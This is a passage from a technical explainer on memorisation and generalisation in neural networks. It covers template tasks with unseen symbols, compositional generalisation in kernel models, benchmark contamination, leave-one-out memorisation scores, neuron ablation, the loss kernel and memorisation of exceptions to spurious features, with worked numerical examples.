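Finally, the comparison should cover several training-set sizes, because a model that fails with 500 examples may pass with 5,000. A model that only stores labels stays at chance on disjoint inputs however many examples it has, while the score of a model that is learning the rule should rise. In the experiments of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, a learning rate that was too high or too low could spoil performance on new symbols even when the training loss was close to zero. One should therefore tune the learning rate and similar settings at each size, on validation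 data that shares no held-out symbols or combinations with the test.

### Unseen symbols: template tasks

Boix-Adserà and colleagues study a family of problems that they call template tasks. A template is a string with wildcards, written α, β and so on. Replacing each wildcard with a different symbol gives an example, and the label depends only on the template. The same/different task has the templates αα and αβ. Another task consists of two short programs:

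- "α = 1; β = −1; print(α)", with label +1
- "α = 1; β = −1; print(β)", with label −1

Any pair of variable names gives a valid example of either program.

In the experiments, the n training examples use an alphabet of n symbols. The validation and test sets each contain 100 examples and have their own alphabets of 100 symbols, so the three sets share no symbols. Training makes 1,000 passes through the data, and the final model comes from the pass with the lowest validation loss. The baseline is a model that always outputs zero, which has a test loss of 1.

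In this design, n sets both the number of examples and the number of different symbols, so a curve over n cannot show which of the two helped. Varying one while holding the other fixed would separate their effects.

### Why fully connected networks cannot transfer

A fully connected network, or MLP, can take an input with one coordinate for every symbol at every position, equal to 1 for the symbol that is there and 0 for the others. With this input and a fixed kernel, the kernel value for two strings depends only on the number of positions at which they have the same symbol. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with any training string, so both have the same kernel value with every training string, and the model must make the same prediction for both.

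Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove a similar result for MLPs whose kernels change during training. The coordinates for C and D are zero in every training example, so the weights attached to them receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. Swapping the second-position weights for C and D turns the network's output for CC into its output for CD. Because these weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping them does not change the distribution of trained networks. The average output over random initialisations, a, is therefore the same for CC and CD.

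The correct labels are +1 and −1, so the expected squared errors are at least (a − 1)² and (a + 1)². For any a, at least one of these is 1 or more, and always answering zero would give an error of 1. The result holds for any depth, number of examples and number of training steps, with either stochastic gradient descent or its common variant Adam.

A single MLP can still get CC and CD right by luck, so a test of this claim should average over several initialisations. The argument also depends on how the input represents the symbols. MLPs can express the right rule, but they do not learn it when trained with this input format.

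### What lets transformers transfer, and how much data it takes

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can compare positions within a string because their attention heads assign weights to pairs of positions using inner products of the symbols' vectors. These inner products give the network access to a table that has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol and a 0 elsewhere. The table stays the same when new symbols replace the old ones. For example, all four entries are 1 for both AA and CC, and only the diagonal entries are 1 for both AB and CD.

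The kernel of a transformer can therefore be larger between AA and BB than between AA and BC, although neither pair of strings shares a symbol. To see how this helps, take n training strings, half of each kind, and suppose that no two share a symbol. Let the kernel be u between different strings of the same kind, w between strings of different kinds, and u + ρ between a string and itself. The correct labels then form a pattern with eigenvalue n(u − w)/2 in the structured component, and the earlier share formula gives the prediction for an unseen string as a fraction of its label:

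$$\frac{n(u-w)/2}{n(u-w)/2+\rho}.$$

For a fixed-kernel MLP, u = w, so the fraction is zero for every n and the memorising component stores all the labels. For a transformer, the fraction approaches 1 as n grows, but slowly if u and w are close. With the illustrative values ρ = 0.5 and u − w = 0.01, the fraction is n/(n + 100), so the model learns half of the rule from 100 examples and 99% of it from 9,900. If u − w were ten times larger, the model would learn 99% of the rule from 990 examples.

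Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove the general version for any finite set of templates, provided no two match the same string. They analyse a very wide one-layer transformer with random weights, in which only the output layer learns, by ridge regression. The error on an unseen string is at most a constant times 1/√n plus a constant times 1/√D, where n is the number of training examples and D is the diversity of the symbols. A diversity of D means that the most common symbol appears in a fraction 1/D of its template's examples. More examples with the same few symbols therefore may not be enough.

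The constants depend on the task and the kernel, so the theorem does not give the number of examples a real network needs. In the experiments, transformers needed many examples to learn such simple rules. Training only the output layer also worked, as the theory predicts, but took more examples and more passes over the data than training the whole network. Longer templates and more wildcards made the task harder. Depth had no clear effect on the test loss with 512 training examples, but deeper networks usually did better with 1,024. A comparison of architectures at one training set size might therefore not hold at another.

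The calculation suggests increasing the difference between u and w. Boix-Adserà and colleagues do this by adding one trainable number, a, to each attention head. This number multiplies an identity matrix in the part of the head that compares positions, which helps the head detect equal symbols. On several template tasks, the change reduced the data needed about tenfold.

### Copying a symbol that never occurred in training

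Some tasks require an unseen symbol in the answer as well as in the input. The simplest is copying, where a model trained on A → A, B → B and C → C has to output D when it receives D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that, in the limit of very long symbol vectors, a transformer with only an attention layer fails at this task at the start of training. In that limit, its neural tangent kernel has two parts. One is delta-type, so learning A → A affects the output for A only when the input is A. The other comes from the symbol's position and affects all inputs equally, which makes the symbols seen in training more likely answers for every input. The loss on D therefore rises slightly at first.

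The remedy is to add a second trainable number, b, to each head, which lets the head pass a symbol's vector directly to the output. The kernel of b links all copying examples, so learning A → A also raises the output for D when the input is D. If only b is trained, the loss on the unseen symbol initially falls exactly as fast as the training loss. The proofs cover only the start of training, but in the experiments ordinary transformers also got worse at copying unseen symbols as the symbols' vectors became longer, while transformers with b succeeded.

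Adding both numbers to every head of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, requires 288 more parameters. The change lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small set of Wikipedia articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. It therefore helped with ordinary language modelling, but these results do not measure transfer to unseen symbols.

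A pretrained GPT-2 also learned a template task better than one with random initial weights, possibly because some of its attention heads already resembled the proposed change. But the task's symbols were probably not new to the pretrained model, since it could have learned something about them in pretraining even if it did not in fine-tuning.

### Unseen combinations of known parts

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analyse tests in which every part of an input is familiar but the combination is new. They consider kernels whose value depends only on how many parts two inputs share. Very wide networks with random weights have such kernels if their inputs represent all parts separately and with equal strength.

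Their main theorem states that the prediction of such a model is a sum of values, one for each part or combination of parts that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. For a training input with two parts,

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

The model's output is the sum of a structured component, f₁ + f₂, and a memorising component, f₁₂, which lets the model fit any training labels. If the test input is a new combination, the f₁₂ term is missing.

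Some rules are therefore out of reach for these kernels. Suppose that A and B belong to one group, D and E belong to another, and the label is +1 for two items from the same group and −1 otherwise. If the pairs (A, B), (D, E), (A, E) and (D, B) are all missing from training, additivity implies

$$f(A,B) + f(D,E) = f(A,E) + f(D,B).$$

The correct labels would make the left side 2 and the right side −2, so the model cannot get all four pairs right, however much data it is trained on. A model of this kind can learn the similar-looking task of deciding which of two items ranks higher, because the difference between two ranks is a sum of one value per item.

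### A worked example with three training pictures

A model may not fully learn a rule even if the rule is additive. Suppose the label is +1 for circles and −1 for squares, the training pictures are a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, and the test picture is a blue square. Let the kernel be 1 for identical pictures, 0.4 for pictures that share only shape or only colour, and 0 for pictures that share neither. This kernel is the sum of 0.4 for a shared shape, 0.4 for a shared colour and a further 0.2 when both are shared.

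The coefficients of the three training pictures satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} \alpha_1 + 0.4\,\alpha_2 + 0.4\,\alpha_3 &= 1,\\ 0.4\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 &= -1,\\ 0.4\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_3 &= 1, \end{aligned}$$

which gives α₁ = 1.471, α₂ = −1.588 and α₃ = 0.412. The value of a part is its kernel weight times the sum of the coefficients of the training pictures that contain it. For "circle", this is 0.4 × (1.471 + 0.412) = 0.753.

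| Picture | Shape | Colour | Pair | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle (training) | 0.753 | −0.047 | 0.294 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Red square (training) | −0.635 | −0.047 | −0.318 | −1.00 | −1 |
| Blue circle (training) | 0.753 | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Blue square (test) | −0.635 | 0.165 | none | −0.47 | −1 |

The model fits all three training labels exactly but predicts less than half of the correct value for the blue square. Part of the shortfall comes from the pair term, which supplies −0.318 of the red square's label but is missing for the blue square. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The rest comes from the colour term. The only blue picture in training was a circle, so blue counts as evidence for a circle. This is an example of what they call shortcut bias.

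Without the blue circle in the training set, the model would predict −0.67 for the blue square, which is closer to −1. Adding this correctly labelled example makes the model worse on the held-out combination because it introduces a spurious link between colour and label.

As in the earlier two-point example, a test that checks only the prediction's sign would miss both problems, even if the kernel value for one shared part fell from 0.4 to 0.1 and the prediction shrank to −0.02.

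### How much the memorisation leak costs

For addition, Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the size of the leak exactly. The inputs are pairs of nine symbols that stand for the numbers from −4 to 4, and the label is their sum. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number belongs to a chosen set of p numbers with mean zero. Let S be the kernel weight of a single part, scaled so that the weights of the two parts and the pair add up to 1. In the picture example, S was 0.4. On every held-out pair, the model predicts the correct sum multiplied by

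$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

| p | Training pairs, out of 81 | m for S = 0.4 | m for S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

With p = 1 and S = 0.4, the model predicts 4.67 for 3 + 4. Its predictions are perfectly correlated with the correct sums, so correlation alone would not show the error. Plotting the predictions against the correct sums and reporting the slope reveals the error. According to the formula, the slope is the same whether the test numbers lie inside or outside the range of the p chosen numbers.

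The architecture affects the leak by changing S. In a random network with ReLU units, S tends to zero as the number of layers grows, because the representation of the whole combination comes to dominate. A very deep network with fixed features would therefore memorise nearly everything in this task.

### When the held-out set creates the shortcut

Shortcut bias can do more than shrink a prediction. In another task from Lippl and Stachenfeld, each input has a context and two features. The label is the category of feature 1 in context 1 and of feature 2 in context 2. Each feature has six possible values, three in each category, so the two contexts give 72 possible inputs.

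The hardest test holds out all inputs in which feature 1 is in category 2 and feature 2 is in category 1. Among the 54 remaining inputs, two thirds of the labels in context 1 are category 1, and two thirds of those in context 2 are category 2. A model can therefore get two thirds of the training labels right by always predicting category 1 in context 1 and category 2 in context 2, and memorise the exceptions. That rule gives the wrong label for every held-out input.

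| Held-out feature pairs, out of 36 | Training accuracy from context alone | Test accuracy from context alone |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 66.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 0% |

The kernel models in this task scored either 0% or 100% on the held-out inputs. With nine pairs held out, they succeeded only if the kernel gave enough weight to pairs of parts relative to single parts, because the correct rule depends on the combination of context and feature. With fewer pairs held out, many more kernels succeeded. The score therefore depends partly on how strongly the tester's choice of held-out inputs correlates context with the label, and running all three versions shows how large this effect is.

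### How far deep networks follow the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld repeated both tasks with image classes instead of symbols. Convolutional networks received pairs or triples of handwritten digits, and ResNets and Vision Transformers (transformers that process image patches) received CIFAR-10 photographs. Each input used randomly chosen images of the required classes. All these networks could change their features during training, so the fixed-kernel theory might not apply to them.

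A conjunction-wise additive function described the networks' average outputs on held-out combinations well. In the addition task, the networks predicted roughly the correct sums multiplied by a factor below 1. This factor was higher when the training set included more of the combinations and when the digits were further apart in the image. The effect of distance is expected if distance makes it harder for a convolutional network to represent the digits as a single combination. In the context task, the networks scored above chance when one or four feature pairs were missing, and below chance when nine were missing.

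There were exceptions. With p = 4, convolutional networks had a lower slope outside the range of the chosen numbers than inside it, although the formula gives the same slope for both. Predictions followed the sums more noisily for ResNets and Vision Transformers, which had not fitted their training data perfectly. In ReLU networks on symbolic inputs, the leak disappeared when the chosen numbers were −4 and 4.

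Networks that learn features could learn the grouping rule, which is impossible for these fixed kernels. After training, hidden units had the same weights for items from the same group, so a unit that learned to respond to some pairs also responded to new ones. Convolutional networks trained on digits did better on this task the farther apart the digits were, but did not transfer at all when the digits were next to each other. The theory therefore does not rule out success once a network learns its own features.

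A tester can design a task that excludes additive solutions. In a variant of the context task, each of the two contexts has two cues, and some feature values never occur with one of that context's cues during training. To respond correctly to these combinations in the test, the model has to learn that both cues mean the same thing, which a sum of values for familiar combinations cannot express.

### When test problems enter the training data

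A test that initially shares no problems with the training data can later overlap with it, which is called contamination. Suppose a model has seen 30% of the problems and gets 95% of those right, but only 50% of the others. Its overall score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50 = 63.5%. Without knowing which problems the model has seen, a reader can't tell from this score that its accuracy on new problems is 50%.

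SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, is an example of how test problems can end up in training data. Its 500 problems come from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Both the issues and the code that fixed them are public, so models can be trained on them. OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), reported that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and the company stopped recommending the benchmark. A model can benefit from this exposure even if it doesn't recall a solution word for word, much as students benefit from seeing an exam paper in advance.

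The audit also found tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found such tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 82 of the 500 problems. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so many of the problems still unsolved may have been faulty. If a test accepts only one way of writing a fix, a model that has seen the original fix has an advantage over one that works out a correct alternative.

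Replacing a test's problems does not guarantee better grading. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but a later audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

One way to check whether a language model's score depends on problems it has seen is to rename the variables or people in those problems. This leaves the answers unchanged, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the original wording. But the model may still recognise a renamed problem, and unusual names can make a problem harder for other reasons.

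A test reveals more when the tester changes a number or condition so that the answer also changes. A model that has stored the original answer will tend to repeat it, while other errors should vary more. The tester should therefore count how many wrong answers match the original one. Someone should also check that each altered problem still has exactly one correct answer.

Problems written after a model's training data ends cannot have been in that data, although they may closely resemble problems that were. A model may score lower on these new problems because the old ones were in its training data (contamination) or because the new ones are harder. An older model whose training ended before either set existed helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose it scores 40% on the old problems and 35% on the new, while the newer model scores 80% and 60%. The older model's 5-point drop roughly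 measures the difference in difficulty, which leaves about 15 points of the newer model's 20-point drop unexplained. Contamination could account for them, but so could a difference in difficulty that affects stronger models more, so the comparison works best when the two sets match closely in topic, length and format.

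## Measuring how much of a trained network's fit is memorised

In the kernel calculation, the memorising component is a separate term, so we can work out exactly how much of each label it stores. A trained network isn't divided this way, so researchers have to remove or disturb something, such as a training example or a few neurons, and see which training labels the network then gets wrong.

### Leaving one example out

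Feldman proposed a definition of label memorisation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A training procedure memorises an example's label if networks trained with the example predict the label and networks trained without it mostly don't. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, turned this into measurements on real data. For example i in the training set S, the score is

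$$\operatorname{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow S \setminus i}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where h is a network trained on all of S in the first term and on S without example i in the second. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights.

Suppose that 100 networks trained with an unusual picture of a bee all label it correctly, but only 20 of 100 networks trained without it do. The picture's score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For a typical picture of a bee, 97 of the 100 networks trained without it might label it correctly, which gives a score of 0.03. A picture of a bee labelled "lamp" would score close to 1.

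Estimating the memorisation score directly, with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes about 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that every run includes some examples and leaves out the rest. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained with a given example and about 1,200 without it, which keeps the standard error below 0.02. The resulting scores describe a training procedure on 70% of the data, not any single network.

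About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. The highest-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the digits vary less and each class has many examples.

The score can miss a memorising component entirely. In the earlier two-point example with ρ = 100, that component stored about 95% of each label, but the model would predict the right sign at either point even without training on it, so both scores would be zero if only the sign counted. If a mislabelled image occurs twice, the exact score of each copy is also near zero, because removing one leaves the other. With 70% subsets, the score would be about 0.3, because the second copy is still present about 70% of the time.

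It can also overestimate memorisation. In the same example with ρ = 1, a model trained only on the input 1 predicts 1 at the input 2, where the label is 2. Adding the second example raises that prediction by 1, but only a third of the increase comes from the memorising component. The rest comes from a steeper slope, which also improves predictions on new inputs.

### Memorised examples that help on rare cases

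When Feldman and Zhang removed every ImageNet training example with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples at random lowered it by about 2.6 points, so the memorised examples contributed more to test accuracy than average.

Feldman attributes memorisation to the long tail of rare subpopulations in real data, some of which have a single example in the training set. Fitting that example's label helps on the few test inputs that resemble it. But a learner cannot distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones during training, so it has to memorise both to benefit from the useful ones. The survey *SoK* (2023) adds that many memorised examples from the tail have no significant effect on any test input.

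To find the useful memorised examples, Feldman and Zhang used the same formula to measure each training example's influence on each test example, meaning how much it raises the chance of a correct prediction. They kept pairs with the same label in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, which involved 888 of the 10,000 test images.

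| CIFAR-100 training set | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the 888 influenced images |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.06% | 72.14% |
| Without the training images in the pairs | 73.52% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Most of them each depended on a single training image. Some of the benefit comes from contamination, because influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were lower, and those pairs of images mostly showed similar objects in different photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

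Feldman and Zhang also tried a way to compute the score that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything below the output layer and retrained only that layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already learned from every label and placed memorised images close to others with the same label. The retrained output layer could therefore predict an image's label without having been trained on that image. Farné and colleagues' four-layer network, described earlier, also stored its memorised labels below the output layer.

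### Removing neurons

Ablation means setting selected neurons in a trained network to zero and checking which predictions change. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained a ResNet-9 until it fitted nearly all of them. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they then removed one neuron at a time, or one whole channel (the output of one filter) in convolutional layers, until the prediction changed. At each step they chose the neuron or channel whose removal seemed likely to worsen the prediction for that image most while worsening predictions for a random batch of other images least.

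On average, removing 5.1 neurons changed the prediction for a mislabelled image, while a correctly labelled one took 15.7. Removing these neurons also reduced performance on the rest of the training set less for mislabelled images than for correctly labelled ones. The neuron count detected mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.89, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image needs fewer removals than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Simply recording when the network learned each example gave an AUC of 0.87, and recording how quickly it forgot held-out examples gave 0.93.

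A low count shows that a prediction is fragile, but not necessarily that it is memorised. The predicted label of an image near the border between two classes could also change after a few removals, even if a general rule produced it.

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used ablation to study groups of images. In their main dataset, Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land backgrounds and most waterbirds on water backgrounds. The background is therefore a spurious feature, and landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and ranked its channels once by the size of the loss gradient for a group and once by the size of the channel's weights. They then set the top one, two or three channels to zero.

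With the gradient ranking, the largest change in training accuracy was 11.96 points for a minority group and 2.15 points for a majority group. Removing channels that store training labels should change training accuracy much more than test accuracy, and the ranking by weight size allows this comparison. The table shows the absolute changes after removing three channels.

| Group | Training accuracy before | Test accuracy before | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy |
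|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 47.83% | 35.68% | 1.63 | 2.17 |
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 69.64% | 56.98% | 10.72 | 0.31 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Waterbirds on land show the pattern that memorisation would produce. Landbirds on water do not show it, although they do when only one channel is removed (4.90 points in training and 0.89 in testing). Both groups are also small, with 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water in the standard training set, so the change of 10.72 points amounts to six birds and the change of 11.96 points to 22.

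The network misclassified more than half of the training images of landbirds on water, so it had not memorised all the labels in the minority groups. Training accuracy in both minority groups was 12 to 13 points higher than test accuracy, which roughly measures how much memorising individual birds could have added. Low-accuracy groups may also have more predictions near the border between classes, so almost any damage to the network would change them more. Removing randomly chosen channels of similar size is a useful control for this. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a few channels help the network fit some minority examples, but weak evidence that memorisation explains most of the difference between the groups.

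### Does memorisation have a location?

Earlier work had suggested that the first layers of a network learn general features and the last few memorise. Maini and colleagues tested this by replacing one layer at a time with its own weights from earlier in training. Restoring the final layers to an early state had little effect on how the network classified the mislabelled training images. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures but were largely the same for mislabelled and correctly labelled images.

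In a second, more direct test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels nearly 100% of the time. The retrained layer had never received those labels, so the other layers must have contained the information. If the wrong labels disappear, the layer may have stored them, but retraining may instead have found a different solution. Maini and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a few neurons scattered over many layers, and they used a form of dropout to steer it into neurons chosen in advance. You and colleagues likewise found their critical channels spread over several early layers rather than concentrated in the last few.

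Results conflict on where memorisation occurs in language models. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes studies that link word-for-word recall to the lower layers and another that reduced it by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence for the lower layers in Pythia, a family of openly available models. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes memorisation as hard to pinpoint and probably distributed.

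There is a similar dispute over image generators. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports that a small set of early attention heads contains 61% of the memorisation neurons found by an earlier method, NeMo. *Finding DoRI* (2025) argues that locating such neurons by their activations cannot work, because very different activation patterns can produce the same memorised image.

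The disagreement may arise partly because the same neurons often contribute to both memorisation and generalisation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied a language model trained on addition problems, some with wrong answers. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, both before and after the model memorised the wrong answers. After memorisation, it responded much more weakly to one memorised sum. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigned repeated text to designated neurons during training, but removing those neurons increasingly damaged performance on other text as training went on.

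Memorisation may be easier to separate as a direction in the space of weights. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) used the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's output is, on average over examples, to changes in its weights. Because of this averaging, a direction that matters to many examples gets a large value, while the value for a direction that matters to only one is divided by the number of examples. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, then kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay in the most sensitive directions.

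With about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together and could not be separated. When the memorised examples were photographs with wrong labels, separation in a late layer worked much better if the Fisher information was computed from correctly labelled images alone, but in practice one would often not know which labels were correct.

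### The loss kernel

Another approach is to disturb all the weights slightly and record how the loss on each example responds. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, sample many sets of weights w close to the trained ones, favouring sets that keep the training loss low. For two examples z and z′ with losses ℓ(z; w) and ℓ(z′; w), the loss kernel is the covariance

$$K(z, z') = \operatorname{Cov}_w\bigl[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\bigr].$$

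The kernel between two examples is large if the same disturbances to the weights raise the loss on both. If two tasks use entirely separate weights, the kernel between them is zero. The diagonal entry K(z, z) is the variance of the loss on z under these disturbances. Adam and colleagues expect it to be large for memorised examples, because fitting a label that no shared feature supports should require more precise weights.

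To test this, they trained an Inception-v1 network on ImageNet after mislabelling 1,000 random images. The average loss variance was 2.138 for the mislabelled images and 1.112 for the others. Using the variance to pick out mislabelled images gave an ROC of 95.8, presumably the area under the ROC curve in per cent. If so, a random mislabelled image has a larger variance than a random correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. Most images with a large variance could still be correctly labelled. Among 1.28 million images, a threshold that caught 900 of the 1,000 mislabelled ones but also flagged 10% of the rest would produce about 128,000 false alarms.

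The method needs only one trained network. Computing a kernel for 10,000 ImageNet images took three hours on four A100 graphics processors, far less computing time than training thousands of networks. However, the result depends on the method's settings. The kernel tends to match images by colour if the samples can move far from the trained weights, and more by the meaning of their classes if the samples have to stay close. Noise in the output layer can also make the losses of all images with the same label move together. Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network this way, so a large covariance between two images with the same label may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

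### Memorised labels spread to similar inputs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that memorised labels in real networks affect predictions on new inputs, which a pure delta-type component would not do. They relabelled CIFAR-10 as "animal" or "object" and then changed the label of each training cat to "object" with probability 30%. A wide ResNet fitted all of these labels. On the test set, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, and its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, although no training label had identified an image as a cat.

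The earlier calculation gives a different result if the memorising component is a pure spike. With labels of +1 for animals and −1 for objects, the average label of a training cat is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A structured component that learned this average would classify nearly every test cat as an animal, and the spikes would fit the training cats labelled as objects. If the network instead gave each test cat the label of the most similar training image, it would classify about 30% of test cats as objects. The next table shows the results if it used the majority label among several similar training cats with independent label errors.

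| Training cats that determine each prediction | Test cats labelled "object" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 11 | 8% |
| All | 0% |

The observed figure is close to the first row. Nakkiran and Bansal prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier behaves this way under mild conditions, and they suspect that networks are local in a similar sense. They conjecture that a model that exactly fits its training data will reproduce the proportions of the training labels within any group of inputs it could learn to recognise. The restriction to recognisable groups matters because a fully connected network, which cannot tell cats from dogs well, did not confine the errors to cats. A ResNet stopped early did not reproduce the errors, because it had not fitted the wrong labels.

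Researchers can measure the width of a memorising component with one extra training run. They give a known fraction of one group wrong labels, train the network until it fits them, and measure the error rate on new members of the group. A rate near zero suggests narrow spikes, and a rate near the chosen fraction suggests that the stored labels also affect predictions on similar inputs.

The gradients measured by Maini and colleagues are also evidence against a pure spike. If the kernel were zero between different images, the gradients of mislabelled and correctly labelled images would be perpendicular. In a ResNet-9, the average gradients of the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

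The influence scores may make the spikes look narrower than they are. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found only 1,641 high-influence pairs, although more than 400,000 training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. They counted only pairs in which both images had the same label and the training image helped the network classify the test image correctly, so a mislabelled cat that spoiled the prediction for a test cat would be left out. The stored label that affects a given test image may also vary between training runs, in which case averaging over thousands of networks would make each influence look small.

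### When training changes the kernel

A fixed kernel can also spread label noise. Nakkiran and Bansal saw this with a Gaussian kernel on MNIST, whose classes that kernel can separate. A kernel of finite width lets stored labels affect predictions on nearby inputs, so their result contradicts the pure spike but not kernel regression in general.

Training changes which inputs count as near each other in a network that learns features. Two photographs of cats may have little in common pixel by pixel, so a fixed kernel could be nearly zero between them. Once the network represents cats in similar ways, a label stored for one photograph can affect the network's output for the other. Adam and colleagues saw this kind of change in the loss kernel of Inception-v1. The kernel had almost no structure at the start of training, roughly separated animals from things by step 710, and showed a distinct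 group of dogs by step 1,388.

The result on mislabelled images may be a sign of the same process. For a network with a fixed kernel, squared loss and an exact fit, slightly disturbing the weights changes the loss by an amount that depends on the inputs but not the labels. Randomly mislabelled images would then have the same average loss variance as the others. The large difference in Inception-v1 must come from a departure from these conditions, such as a kernel shaped by the labels or the different loss function used for classification.

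It might seem that one could allow for the change by measuring the kernel at the end of training and applying the share formula, λ/(λ + ρ), to that. This can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that training has produced a structured component with the kernel

$$K_s(x, x') = c\,u(x)\,u(x'),$$

where the learned feature u equals the label, +1 or −1, at each of the n training inputs. The list of labels is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue cn. With c = 0.01, n = 1,000 and ρ = 1, the eigenvalue is 10 and the formula gives the structured component 91% of the labels. The result is the same for random labels, even though u would then be unrelated to the labels of new inputs. The feature itself has memorised them.

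Feldman and Zhang's low-compute score failed for this reason. With a learned kernel, a large structured share is evidence of a rule only if the labels used to calculate it were not used to train the features.

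## How memorisation lets a model keep a spurious feature

If a model relies on a spurious feature that gives the right label for 90% of the training examples, it still gets the other 10% wrong, and it could learn the core feature from those errors. But it can also memorise the labels of those exceptions first, which removes the errors. Training loss then reaches zero with the core feature mostly unlearned. The memorised labels don't help with a new exception, so the model uses the spurious feature and gets the answer wrong.

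### A model with a core feature, a spurious feature and noise

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study this effect in a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1, say cow or camel. A second attribute a is also +1 or −1, say grass or sand. Each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \varepsilon).$$

The core feature x_y is close to y. The spurious feature x_a is close to a, and the factor γ sets its scale. The last part, ε, consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². They carry no information about y or a, like irrelevant pixels that differ from one photograph to the next. In training, a equals y with probability p, but at test time the two are unrelated.

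Bayat and colleagues set p = 0.9 and γ = 5 and trained the model twice with the same procedure, once without the noise and once with it. Both times it learned the background first. Without the noise, the model could fit the cows on sand only by moving weight to the core feature, and it eventually classified new inputs of both kinds correctly. With the noise, it used ε to fit the exceptions and reached zero training loss, but failed on new exceptions.

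### How the noise takes over the exceptions

The kernel of a linear model is the inner product of the two inputs, which here is

$$K(x, x') = x_y x'_y + \gamma^2 x_a x'_a + \varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon'.$$

The noise term is delta-type, as in the linear models of Mallinar and colleagues, and its height is ρ = σ²d. On new inputs, the model therefore makes the same predictions as a ridge regression on the other two features with ridge parameter ρ.

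Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 900 with the usual background and 100 exceptions. To keep the arithmetic simple, let x_y = y and x_a = a exactly, and let the noise vectors of different inputs be perpendicular. Write u for what the core feature contributes towards the correct label and v for what the background contributes on a typical example. The output, counted as positive when it has the right sign, is u + v on a typical input and u − v on an exception. The fit minimises

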